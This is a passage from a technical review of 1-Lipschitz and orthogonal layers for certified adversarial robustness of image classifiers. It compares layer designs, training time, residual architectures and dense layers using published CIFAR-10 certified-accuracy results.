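| SOC | 2021 | exp(A) x = (I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …) x |
| LOT | 2022 | V (VᵀV)^(−1/2) x |
| AOL | 2022 | V D^(−1/2) x |
| CPL | 2022 | x − (2/‖V‖²) V σ(Vᵀx + b) |
| SLL | 2023 | x − 2 V D⁻¹ σ(Vᵀx + b) |
| BRO | 2025 | x − 2 V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀx |

Cayley, SOC, LOT and BRO aim for exact orthogonality and differ mainly in how much computation they need. The Cayley layer, by Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter, works on the Fourier transform of the image, where a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately. This splits the convolution matrix, which has 65,536 rows, into 1,024 matrices of 64 by 64, and the formula needs one inverse for each. Every layer must also compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, including at test time.

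SOC applies an ordinary convolution once for each term of the series, so computation and memory grow with the number of terms. It needs no Fourier transform, but it repeats the convolution at test time as well as during training. Cutting the series short leaves the layer only approximately orthogonal.

LOT uses the orthogonal matrix closest to V, but finding it requires a matrix square root, which takes many steps of Newton's method. By Lai and colleagues' count, computing LOT's weights with ten steps takes about 40 times as many operations as computing Cayley's.

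BRO, the layer designed by Lai and colleagues, needs no iteration. It is built from a matrix V that can have fewer columns than rows, which makes the matrix to invert smaller. The result is always a reflection, which reverses some directions and leaves the rest unchanged, so a single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. Lai and colleagues timed BRO, LOT and SOC in a ten-layer network with 64 initial channels. LOT took 4.7 times as long to train as BRO. SOC trained about 18% faster than BRO but took nearly eight times as long at test time.

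AOL, CPL and SLL accept a looser bound in return for simpler calculations. AOL has the same form as LOT, with the diagonal matrix D in place of VᵀV, so it needs no matrix square root. It is exactly orthogonal if the columns of V are perpendicular. If V has two columns of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, AOL's singular values are 1 and 0.58, whereas LOT's are both 1. (The CHORD LiResNet and LipNeXt papers print AOL with D⁻¹ instead of D^(−1/2). That version is not 1-Lipschitz, since for the single number V = 0.5 it multiplies the input by 2.)

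CPL and SLL resemble BRO with a ReLU inside and a substitute for VᵀV that takes less computation. CPL divides by a single number, the square of V's largest singular value. This can shrink some inputs much more than the Lipschitz bound requires. For example, when all the ReLUs are active, a direction in which V's singular value is 71% of the largest vanishes from the output. SLL uses the entries of VᵀV to scale each column of V separately, so it does not need to estimate the largest singular value. Both layers add their result to the input, which makes ReLU usable again. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

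Training may remove much of this looseness. According to the LipNeXt paper (Hu et al.), experiments have found that AOL, CPL and SLL layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training, even if they did not start that way. If most designs lead to similar matrices, swapping one for another should change certified accuracy only modestly.

### Swapping layers in a fixed network

Two later experiments tested this on CIFAR-10. For the CHORD LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues changed only the dense (fully connected) layers of their network, keeping the convolutions, the training settings and the mix of real and generated images the same. The dense layers include eight large ones near the output, which hold roughly 40% of the network's 83 million parameters.

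The comparison includes three layers not described above. CHORD makes a matrix orthogonal using Cholesky factorization, a stable way of making its rows perpendicular. The Sandwich layer, from 2023, places an activation between two constrained matrices. The regular layer is unconstrained and trained with GloRo. The matrix exponential is the dense form of SOC. All figures are percentages.

| Dense layer | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
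|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 85.1 | 75.4 | 63.7 | 50.0 |
| SLL | 85.5 | 75.6 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| Sandwich | 85.4 | 76.1 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
| Regular (GloRo) | 86.1 | 77.0 | 65.6 | 52.4 |
| Cayley | 86.3 | 77.2 | 65.5 | 52.1 |
| Matrix exponential | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.7 | 53.6 |
| CHORD | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |

The gap between the best and worst layers is 2.7 points at 36/255, 3.0 at 72/255 and 3.6 at 108/255. At 36/255, the three orthogonal layers average 77.8% and the three looser ones (AOL, SLL and Sandwich) average 75.7%, so exact orthogonality seems to add about two points. The advantage is less consistent at the larger radii, where SLL is slightly ahead of Cayley. CHORD and the matrix exponential are nearly tied, and Hu and colleagues chose CHORD because an epoch took 32 seconds instead of 51.

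AOL has the lowest certified accuracy at radius 108/255 in this experiment, even though AOL Large still holds the record at that radius among models trained without generated data. The layer alone is therefore unlikely to explain the record. The loss function in the original AOL paper, which favors large margins, is a more likely explanation.

Lai and colleagues kept the dense layers fixed and changed the convolutional backbone, the layers that extract features from the image. Every version used the LiResNet design, the same generated data and the new loss they had developed for BRONet. In the table, "Regularized" means LiResNet's own GloRo convolutions, and "Cholesky" means the method behind CHORD applied to convolutions.

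| Backbone | Convolutional layers | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 65.1 | 52.2 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 53.3 |
| SLL | 12 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| Cayley | 6 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| Regularized | 12 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| BRO | 12 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |

Here the gap is 1.9 points at 36/255 and 2.3 at each of the larger radii. Even this may exaggerate the differences in quality, because LOT, Cayley and Cholesky used so much memory that Lai and colleagues had to give them fewer layers. Among the backbones with the full 12 layers, the gap at 36/255 is 1.5 points, almost all of it due to SLL. BRO, SOC and the regularized convolution are within 0.2 points of each other at that radius and 0.4 at the other two. But memory use also matters when comparing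 layers, and BRO's main advantage may be that it allows 12 orthogonal layers where LOT allows two.

BRO makes a similarly small difference elsewhere. Without generated data or the new loss, BRONet-L certifies 70.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255, compared with 69.8% for CHORD LiResNet, and it leads by 0.8 points at 72/255 and 0.1 at 108/255. On ImageNet, after Lai and colleagues had changed the loss and the pooling, adding BRO layers raised certified accuracy by 0.5 points at 36/255, 1.1 at 72/255 and 0.8 at 108/255. They also compared SOC, LOT and BRO on CIFAR-100 in a smaller network at three widths, and the best layer beat the worst by 0.8 to 1.3 points at 36/255.

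Both experiments have limits. Each team's own layer came first or tied for first, and every layer was trained with the same settings, which may suit some better than others. Each experiment also changed only part of the network. SLL trails the best design by 2.5 points in the dense layers and by 1.5 in the backbone, so a network using it in both might trail by about four points if the two gaps add.

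### Why the published gaps were wider

The layers from the stronger papers do worse in the swap experiments than those from the weaker papers, which suggests that better layers did not cause the six-point rise between 2019 and 2022. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, first for each layer's published model, trained without generated data, and then in the two experiments.

| Layer | Published model | Dense-layer swap | Backbone swap |
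|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 61.4 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| SOC | 62.6 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| AOL | 64.0 | 75.4 | – |
| LOT | 64.3 | – | 76.4 |
| SLL | 64.8 | 75.6 | 76.8 |

Of the five designs, Cayley and SOC have the lowest published figures but the highest in both experiments. LOT may have ranked low because its backbone had only two layers. But SLL had as many layers as SOC and still scored lower in the experiments, although its published figure is 2.2 points higher.

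The published models differed in size, architecture, activation and loss as well as in their layers. They ranged from 2 million parameters for BCOP to 236 million for CPL. Li and colleagues put BCOP layers in a plain convolutional network from 2018 and trained it with a hinge loss. The SOC result that later papers quote comes from a model with a different activation, Householder, and an extra loss term that rewards large margins. The AOL paper also used its own loss.

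Later work improved SOC models by changing these other choices. The 2022 model SOC-20+CRC kept the SOC layer and beat SOC-20 by 3.9 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. That gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst results in either swap experiment.

The swap results also depend on when training stops. Hu and colleagues plotted certified accuracy during training for each dense layer. The regular layer, which has to learn to be nearly orthogonal, did comparatively poorly at first and overtook SLL and Sandwich only after about 300 to 600 epochs, so a shorter experiment would have ranked it below both.

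## How much did longer training add?

Longer training can raise certified accuracy as much as a better layer does. In an experiment that changed only the training time, increasing it from 2 hours to 24 raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 by 4.0 points on average, and by 6.0 points for one type of layer. The contribution of longer training to the published record is unknown because the record papers' comparison tables do not list the number of epochs (passes through the training images) for each model.

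### Why Lipschitz networks train slowly

Lipschitz networks tend to underfit. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) says that fitting the training data is generally harder for them than generalizing to new images. In the CHORD LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues note that enlarging LiResNet beyond about a dozen blocks brought diminishing returns, although the network still could not overfit CIFAR-10.

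A 1-Lipschitz network can fit even random labels, as Béthune and colleagues showed by training one. But certified training also requires a margin on each image, and the Lipschitz bound limits how much the scores can differ between two nearby images of different classes. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) reports in its technical appendix that the training loss falls only logarithmically with the number of epochs. Going from 1,000 epochs to 2,000 lowers the loss about as much as going from 100 to 200, so researchers usually stop long before the loss levels off.

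The constraint also adds computation to every training step. Most Lipschitz layers compute their weights from free parameters, and training has to pass gradients back through that calculation. Brau and colleagues point out that this happens in every layer on every forward and backward pass. The calculation does not involve the images, so a larger batch reduces the extra computation per image. SOC and CPL instead do most of their extra computation on the images. During training, SOC typically applies five convolutions per layer and CPL applies two.

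The difference grows with width, because doubling the number of channels quadruples the arithmetic in an ordinary convolution but multiplies the weight calculation in AOL, BCOP, Cayley, LOT and SLL by about eight. For Cayley and LOT, that calculation also grows with the number of pixels, because they treat each spatial frequency separately.

Some later work reduced this computation. In *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, Singla and Feizi cut SOC's training time per epoch by more than 30% in networks with many SOC layers. LipNeXt's optimizer starts from orthogonal matrices and multiplies them by small rotations, so there are no free parameters to convert. Hu and colleagues approximate these rotations with at most five extra matrix multiplications per update, and restore exact orthogonality once per epoch because small errors build up.

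### Seven layers on a fixed time budget

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) trained every model for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. They tested seven layers (BCOP, Cayley, SOC, AOL, LOT, CPL and SLL) in the same convolutional network, which had no skip connections. The network came in four sizes, XS, S, M and L, with about 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100 million parameters (fewer for BCOP). They trained every model without generated data, using MaxMin activations and a loss with a target margin of 0.40, twice what a certificate at 36/255 requires.

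For each layer and size, Prach and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay in two-hour runs and used the best one for the longer runs. This may understate the benefit of longer training, since the best settings for two hours might not be the best for 24.

The table gives the number of epochs each model completed in 2 hours on CIFAR-10. The longer runs had about 5 and 12 times as many.

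| Layer | XS | S | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 836 | 797 | 522 | 194 |
| AOL | 837 | 763 | 367 | 83 |
| SLL | 735 | 703 | 353 | 79 |
| SOC | 371 | 336 | 201 | 77 |
| BCOP | 127 | 125 | 94 | 24 |
| Cayley | 356 | 214 | 70 | 17 |
| LOT | 222 | 68 | 11 | – |

At size M, an epoch took about 14 seconds with CPL, 36 seconds with SOC, 103 seconds with Cayley and 11 minutes with LOT. CPL was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution. SOC applies five convolutions but was only about three times slower than an ordinary one, probably because a graphics card does much of the work in parallel. After training, AOL and BCOP run as fast as an ordinary convolution, because their weights no longer change.

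Memory was a second constraint. Training memory roughly doubled from one model size to the next for some layers, but grew faster for BCOP, Cayley and LOT. The L version of LOT did not fit into 80 gigabytes because training stores the intermediate results of ten Newton steps. A smaller batch does not help, since those results depend only on the weights. With two steps the model fitted, but its accuracy was not competitive.

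Cayley and LOT also need more memory after training, because they store a separate matrix for each spatial frequency. For a 32 by 32 image, Cayley stores about 57 times as many numbers as an ordinary 3 by 3 convolution, and LOT about 114 times as many.

The next table gives the best certified accuracy at 36/255 for each layer and time budget, in percent, with the size that achieved it.

| Layer | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours | Gain from 2 to 24 hours |
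|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 60.3 (M) | 66.0 (M) | 66.3 (M) | 6.0 |
| CPL | 61.6 (M) | 64.7 (M) | 65.2 (L) | 3.6 |
| LOT | 59.6 (XS) | 62.7 (XS) | 64.6 (S) | 5.0 |
| SLL | 59.8 (S) | 61.5 (M) | 62.8 (M) | 3.0 |
| AOL | 57.9 (S) | 61.0 (S) | 61.5 (L) | 3.6 |
| BCOP | 57.9 (M) | 59.9 (M) | 61.5 (L) | 3.6 |
| Cayley | 58.1 (S) | 60.2 (M) | 61.1 (S) | 3.0 |

CPL was ahead after 2 hours of training, but SOC overtook it by 10 hours and stayed ahead. LOT moved from fourth place to third, and Cayley dropped from fifth to last. Two of the paper's authors, Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert, had designed AOL, but it finished near the bottom, so the test does not seem to favor their layer.

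Increasing training time from 2 to 10 hours raised certified accuracy by 3.0 points on average, and increasing it to 24 hours added another 1.0. That is about 1.3 points per doubling of training time up to 10 hours and 0.8 points per doubling after that. Clean accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average between 2 and 24 hours, so better classification accompanied most of the 4.0-point gain in certified accuracy.

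Larger networks needed more training time, so which network size did better could depend on how long the models trained. After 2 hours, every L model was worse than the M model with the same layer, and the L version of SLL certified 38.9% of the test images. After 24 hours it certified 62.3%, and the L models for AOL, BCOP and CPL had passed their M versions. The L models were still improving, gaining an average of 2.5 points between 10 and 24 hours.

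More epochs did not make up for a weaker layer. Prach and colleagues also tried 1 by 1 kernels, which make each epoch faster but stop a convolution from combining neighboring pixels. The 3 by 3 kernels did better in almost all cases. With SOC at size M, they reached 66.3% after 24 hours, compared with 55.6% for the 1 by 1 kernels.

Individual results are somewhat noisy, so differences of about a point between layers may not be meaningful. The S version of CPL, for example, scored 61.1% after both 2 and 10 hours of training, then 64.2% after 24.

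Training time mattered even more on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, where the inputs were 256 by 256 pixel crops. At size M, BCOP trailed CPL by 57.9 points after 2 hours and by 2.3 points after 24 hours.

### Equal hours and equal epochs

After 24 hours of training, the best layer was 5.2 points ahead of the worst, compared with two to three points in the swap experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues. Cayley, which beat SLL in both of those experiments, came last here.

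This is partly because the swap experiments did not limit training time. The next table shows the same results from Prach and colleagues, but only for M models that trained for a few hundred epochs or fewer. The epoch counts for the longer runs are multiples of the two-hour counts.

| Layer | Epochs | Hours | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | 94 | 2 | 57.9 |
| LOT | 132 | 24 | 58.7 |
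| SOC | 201 | 2 | 60.3 |
| Cayley | 350 | 10 | 60.2 |
| SLL | 353 | 2 | 57.4 |
| AOL | 367 | 2 | 57.0 |
| CPL | 522 | 2 | 61.6 |

BCOP, LOT, SOC and Cayley, the four layers designed to be orthogonal, each beat SLL and AOL with fewer epochs. Cayley leads SLL by 2.8 points at almost the same number of epochs. After 24 hours it trails SLL by 1.8 points at this size, because SLL has completed five times as many epochs. Orthogonal layers seem to learn more per epoch, but most need more time per epoch.

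Their early advantage also shrinks. BCOP reached 60.5% after about 1,130 epochs and Cayley reached 61.0% after 840, while AOL and SLL reached 60.7% and 61.5% after about 1,800 epochs.

Prach and colleagues doubt that slow layers do worse because they complete fewer epochs, since SOC and LOT are fairly slow but did well. At size S, LOT reached 64.6% in about 800 epochs, while AOL reached 60.8% in more than 9,000. They argue that the most important factor is how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can do this by design, AOL and LOT start training close to it, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. The results fit this account only loosely, because LOT beat SLL. The LiResNet design used in the swap experiments has residual connections, which may be another reason the gaps there were smaller.

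### The learning curves of CHORD LiResNet

Rankings can also change within a run. In CHORD LiResNet, the regular (GloRo) dense layer overtook SLL and Sandwich after about 300 to 600 epochs. Hu and colleagues attribute its slow start to the size of the dense layers, and they expect GloRo to converge more slowly on these than on convolutions. GloRo estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix until the largest singular value dominates. Larger matrices need more repetitions before the estimate gives a reliable gradient. The dense layers have 2,048 neurons each, whereas for a convolution the difficulty depends only on its small kernel.

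These curves are weaker evidence about training length than separate runs would be. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate toward the end, so a network 300 epochs into a long run may do worse than one trained for 300 epochs in total. Prach and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a complete schedule into each time budget.

Hu and colleagues timed three of the dense layers on the same A100 machine. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 32.4 seconds with CHORD, 37.8 with Cayley and 51.2 with the matrix exponential. Training for 1,000 epochs with CHORD therefore takes 9 hours, enough time for 857 epochs with Cayley or 633 with the matrix exponential. Since CHORD and the matrix exponential tied after equal numbers of epochs, CHORD would probably have done better than the matrix exponential given equal training time.

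### Training length in the record papers

In the test by Prach and colleagues, longer training raised the M version of SOC from 60.3% to 66.3%. The first result is below the 61.4% published for Cayley in 2021, and the second is 0.7 points below the 67.0% listed in the technical appendix for SOC-15+CRC, a smaller version of the 2022 model SOC-20+CRC. Differences in training length could therefore have produced gaps as large as those between the record-setting papers of those years.

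It is hard to establish how much accuracy longer training added, because the comparison tables in the CHORD LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt papers don't list epochs for CIFAR-10. They list accuracies, and the last two also list parameter counts. Prach and colleagues note that published runs often used larger networks and longer training than their own.

Earlier papers also differed in how they obtained results for rival models. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL, retrained SOC with a common set of training choices. It reproduced the best Cayley model reported by that method's designers, and copied the published figures for an improved version of SOC because the code was not yet public. An accuracy gap in such a comparison may reflect the training as well as the layer.

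The more recent models have more similar training settings. CHORD LiResNet keeps most of LiResNet's settings, including the learning rate, and LipNeXt follows the CHORD LiResNet recipe, so training length is a less likely explanation for the gaps between these three models. But the main experiments in the CHORD LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt papers don't compare the same model trained for different lengths of time, so they cannot show how much of the rise since 2022 came from longer training.

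Even a full list of epoch counts would need careful reading, because an epoch can contain different amounts of data. CHORD LiResNet trains on batches of 256 real and 768 generated images. If an epoch means one pass through the 50,000 real images, the network trains on 200,000 images per epoch, four times as many as the networks of Prach and colleagues. Both still get about 195 weight updates per epoch, because Prach and colleagues used batches of 256 images.

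## How much did wider and deeper residual networks add?

Residual connections, extra depth and width, and large dense layers together added between five and six percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, compared with a plain convolutional network with similar training and no generated data. About half of the gain came with LiResNet in 2023 and the rest with the dense layers of CHORD LiResNet.

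### Why ordinary residual blocks weaken certificates

A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network g, so that r(x) = x + g(x). This shortcut made very deep image classifiers trainable, but it did not help certified training at first. In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues note that residual networks had lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than plain convolutional networks in several earlier papers.

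They blame the usual bound on the block's Lipschitz constant. If g has Lipschitz constant K, then for any two inputs

‖r(x) − r(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + K)·‖x − x′‖.

The block stretches distances by 1 + K only if the change in g(x) points in the same direction as the change in x. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. If the two changes are perpendicular, the block stretches distances by at most √(1 + K²).

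The gap grows quickly with depth. With K = 0.5, the bound for one block is 1.5, while the perpendicular case gives 1.12. Over 12 blocks, the values are 130 and 3.8, so in the perpendicular case a certificate based on the bound would have a radius 34 times too small. Trained blocks may not behave like random ones, and Hu and colleagues argue only that alignment is unlikely. But GloRo training includes the bound in the loss, which penalizes a large K even when the block's true constant is harmless, and a block with a very small K does little more than pass its input through.

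*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) describes a method that gives ordinary residual networks much tighter upper bounds than the common methods based on each layer's largest singular value. It uses semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimization. Such methods take more computation, which is a serious drawback if training needs a new bound at every step.

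### A residual block that is a single convolution

Hu and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from inside the block. Their linear residual block computes

r(x) = x + Conv(x).

Both terms are linear in x, so their sum is also a convolution. Its kernel is the branch's kernel with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration then estimates the largest singular value of the combined kernel, so the bound 1 + K is no longer needed. For example, a branch that rotates its input by 90 degrees without changing its length has K = 1, which gives an old bound of 2, but the combined layer stretches every input by exactly √2.

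A MinMax activation follows each block and makes the network nonlinear. The bound for the whole network is still a product over blocks, so using linear blocks removes the looseness within each block but not between blocks.

A linear residual block can compute only what a plain convolution can, but it trains differently. When the convolution's weights are small, the block is close to the identity, so the signal and its gradient pass through many blocks almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues also multiply the convolution's output by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, and by a learned factor for each channel. They took both scaling factors from work on residual networks without normalization layers. Lai and colleagues later reused the idea in BRONet, where they add the identity to a scaled copy of the free parameters before computing the orthogonal layer.

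A nonlinear residual block can also have a tight bound if its two layers share their weights, as in CPL and SLL. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, proved that the block

x − 2 V D⁻¹ σ(Vᵀx + b)

is 1-Lipschitz if σ is ReLU, tanh or sigmoid and D is a diagonal matrix large enough that D − VᵀV has no negative eigenvalues. CPL and SLL correspond to different choices of D.

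A block with a single weight v, a single number d and ReLU shows why this works. The block has slope 1 where the ReLU is off and slope 1 − 2v²/d where it is on, which lies between −1 and 1 as long as d is at least v². The branch's slope is never positive, so it never adds to the skip connection's slope of 1. The 1 + K rule doesn't account for this and can give a bound as high as 3 for the same block. The proof does not cover GroupSort, which is one reason SLL networks use ReLU.

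### Depth

To test the linear block, Hu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at several depths. They tested only LiResNet beyond 18 blocks. All the networks had 256 channels, used GloRo to control the Lipschitz constant and were trained with EMMA, a loss that the LiResNet paper also introduced. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent.

| Blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
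|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| 18 | Did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| 24 | – | – | 66.8 |
| 30 | – | – | 66.9 |
| 36 | – | – | 66.9 |

The plain network got worse with depth, even though a deeper network can represent more functions. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 77.9% with 6 layers to 72.5% with 12, so the problem was not limited to certification. LiResNet can represent the same functions as the plain network at each depth, and its bound is also a product of convolution norms. Its lead of 1.5 points at 6 blocks and 7.1 points at 12 must therefore come from easier training rather than a tighter bound.

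The ordinary residual network did not get worse with depth, which suggests that its shortcuts also kept it trainable, but it stayed 5 to 7 points below LiResNet. Each of its blocks contains two convolutions, so its 6-block version has as many backbone convolutions as the 12-block LiResNet, yet its certified accuracy was 6.0 points lower. This is consistent with the 1 + K bound being the obstacle, although the two types of block also place the activation differently.

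A smaller experiment with transformers supports the same explanation. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which mix information between parts of the image, and feed-forward layers, which are ordinary residual blocks. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Hu and colleagues replaced it with a fixed mixing of positions. They then replaced the feed-forward blocks with linear residual blocks. This second change raised certified accuracy from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100, though neither version matched LiResNet.

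Making LiResNet deeper raised certified accuracy only modestly. Going from 6 to 18 blocks added 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the depth to 36 blocks added another 0.3. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, certified accuracy peaked at 30.7% with 24 blocks and fell to 30.4% with 36.

The plain six-layer network, which had no residual connections, certified 64.0%, 5.6 points more than the 58.4% of the original GloRo network of 2021. The two networks also differed in loss, width and training setup. LiResNet's best result without generated data is 8.5 points above the original GloRo figure, so about two-thirds of that improvement did not depend on the new block.

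### Width

In its main results, the LiResNet paper reports 64.4% certified accuracy for a small model with 5 million parameters and 66.9% for a large one with 49 million. The large model is wider, with 512 channels instead of 128, but it also has 12 blocks instead of 6.

In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues fixed the depth at 12 blocks and measured certified accuracies of 64.6%, 65.6%, 66.3% and 66.9% at widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. The 128-channel network in this experiment has the small model's width and the large model's depth. Of the 2.5-point gain, doubling the small model's depth therefore contributed about 1.2 points, and quadrupling its width contributed the other 1.3.

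Successive doublings of the width added 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6 points, though each roughly quadrupled the number of weights in the backbone. Hu and colleagues describe width as a more dependable way to improve the network than depth. On CIFAR-10, however, 30 blocks of 256 channels reached the same 66.9% as 12 blocks of 512 channels.

The plain six-layer network scored 64.0%. The residual connection added 1.5 points, doubling the depth added 0.8 and doubling the width added 0.6, bringing the result to 66.9%.

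The number of free parameters can also matter when depth and width stay the same. Lai and colleagues trained two versions of BRONet, both with 12 backbone blocks of 512 channels and eight dense layers. The medium version has 37 million parameters because each of its orthogonal layers starts from a narrower matrix, and the large version has 68 million. Without generated data or their new loss, the medium version reached 68.9% certified accuracy and the large one 70.2%. The large version also used a different kind of dense layer, so the 1.3-point difference is not purely an effect of size.

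### How much did SLL owe to its size?

SLL X-Large, whose certified accuracy was first published as 65.8%, had 236 million parameters, nearly five times as many as the large LiResNet. It had 120 narrow convolutional layers with 70 channels each, followed by 15 dense layers with 4,096 features each.

Hu and colleagues suspected that this result came from the network's size rather than from SLL's way of bounding a residual block. They replaced the linear residual layers in the large LiResNet architecture with SLL layers. The modified network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.5%, 7.4 points below LiResNet and 6.3 below SLL X-Large. On CIFAR-100 it was 30.2%, compared with 38.3% for LiResNet. They concluded that SLL X-Large's performance came mainly from its large number of parameters.

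Araujo and colleagues' own results support part of that conclusion. Their four models, with 41, 78, 118 and 236 million parameters, reached certified accuracies of 62.6%, 64.3%, 65.0% and 65.8%. The error that Hu and colleagues found in the SLL code affects these figures, so only the trend is useful here. It suggests that going from the smallest model to the largest added about three percentage points.

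Size does not explain the rest of the drop to 59.5%. The smallest SLL model has fewer parameters than the large LiResNet architecture, yet its certified accuracy is about three points higher than that of the SLL version of that architecture. The code error is also unlikely to explain the low score, since it tends to inflate certified accuracy.

The backbone swap by Lai and colleagues suggests that the gains came largely from the surrounding network and the training. With eight extra dense layers, generated data and a different loss, SLL trailed LiResNet's own convolutions by only 1.3 points.

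The loss may account for an important part of the difference. Araujo and colleagues trained SLL with a loss that requires a margin and rescales the scores, as does the loss used by Lai and colleagues. A 1-Lipschitz network needs such a loss because, unlike a GloRo network, it cannot enlarge its own scores. If the 2023 test used LiResNet's loss unchanged, SLL was at a disadvantage. The test is good evidence that SLL layers were not enough by themselves, but the 7.4-point gap probably overstates how much worse they are.

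### Why more blocks stopped helping

LiResNet stopped improving with size while it was still underfitting, whereas an ordinary network that stops improving as it grows has often begun to overfit.

In the CHORD LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues suggest that small amounts of looseness multiply from block to block. If each block's bound is 5% higher than the stretch the network actually achieves along the directions that matter, the overall bound is 1.8 times the actual stretch for 12 blocks and 5.8 times for 36. Training can compensate only by constraining every block more tightly, which uses up the capacity the extra blocks were supposed to add.

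Hu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and do not measure the looseness at different depths. Later evidence suggests that looseness is not the only cause. LipNeXt's blocks preserve length exactly, so almost no looseness can build up in its backbone. However, Hu and colleagues found that LipNeXt also stopped improving with depth on a subset of ImageNet, while it continued to improve with width.

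### What the dense layers added

Adding more of the same blocks helped little, so Hu and colleagues tried other ways to enlarge the network. The table lists their experiments in order, with certified accuracy at 36/255 in percent. Each experiment includes the earlier changes they kept.

| Change to LiResNet | Kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (12 blocks, 512 channels) | – | 70.0 | 41.5 |
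| 8 spatial mixing blocks after the last convolution | No | 70.2 | 41.2 |
| 1 spatial mixing block after every convolution | No | 70.3 | 41.7 |
| 8 dense layers before the classification layer | Yes | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| 16 dense layers instead of 8 | No | 73.7 | 44.0 |
| Cholesky orthogonalization in the neck | Yes | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| CHORD layers in place of the 8 dense layers | Yes | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Better use of generated data | Yes | 78.1 | 50.1 |

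The starting point of 70.0% is higher than the 66.9% above because it already includes generated data. The changes to the network added 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, and better use of generated data added the last 2.5.

Spatial mixing was meant to provide some of the benefit of attention. A convolution combines only neighboring positions, while a spatial mixing block computes each position's new value from all 256 positions of the feature map. The block multiplies every channel by the same matrix, I + W, where W is 256 by 256, so its Lipschitz constant is easy to compute. Spatial mixing added at most 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, and placing eight blocks after the convolutions slightly lowered the result on CIFAR-100.

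Hu and colleagues saw no great difference when they divided the channels into as many as 32 groups with a separate matrix for each. With 32 groups, eight of these blocks would have nearly 17 million weights instead of about half a million, so the number of parameters alone does not determine whether an addition helps.

The eight dense layers were the most effective change to the network, adding 3.4 points. Each has 4.2 million weights, and together they account for the growth from 49 million parameters in LiResNet to 83 million in CHORD LiResNet. Another eight would have added almost as many parameters but only 0.3 points.

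Hu and colleagues next changed the neck, the layers that turn the feature map into a single vector. They had controlled these layers with GloRo, and making them orthogonal instead added 1.1 points. Lai and colleagues, who reuse this design, explain that the neck's convolution is easier to constrain than the others because it works on patches of the feature map that do not overlap. Bounding the matrix that it applies to each patch therefore bounds the whole convolution. Hu and colleagues kept GloRo in the rest of the network to avoid the computation that Fourier transforms require.

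Replacing the eight dense layers with CHORD layers added another 1.1 points. The name stands for Cholesky-orthogonalized residual dense.

### How a CHORD layer works

A CHORD layer starts from a square matrix V of free parameters and adds the identity, giving M = I + V. The next step is to compute MMᵀ and find its Cholesky factor, the lower triangular matrix C with positive diagonal entries for which CCᵀ = MMᵀ. The layer's weight matrix is then

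W = C⁻¹M.

This matrix is orthogonal, because

WWᵀ = C⁻¹MMᵀ(C⁻¹)ᵀ = C⁻¹CCᵀ(C⁻¹)ᵀ = I.

Since C is triangular, a computer can solve CW = M one row at a time, without inverting C.

For example, suppose M has the rows (3, 4) and (1, 0). Then MMᵀ has the rows (25, 3) and (3, 1), and C has the rows (5, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first row of W is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 0.6 times this row from (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48), and dividing that by 0.8 gives the second row, (0.8, −0.6). Both rows have length 1, and they are perpendicular.

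The result is the same as that of the Gram–Schmidt process, the textbook method of making vectors perpendicular one after another. Hu and colleagues prefer the Cholesky version because it is faster and less sensitive to rounding errors. They report that it usually takes half as long as the Cayley transform to produce an orthogonal matrix.

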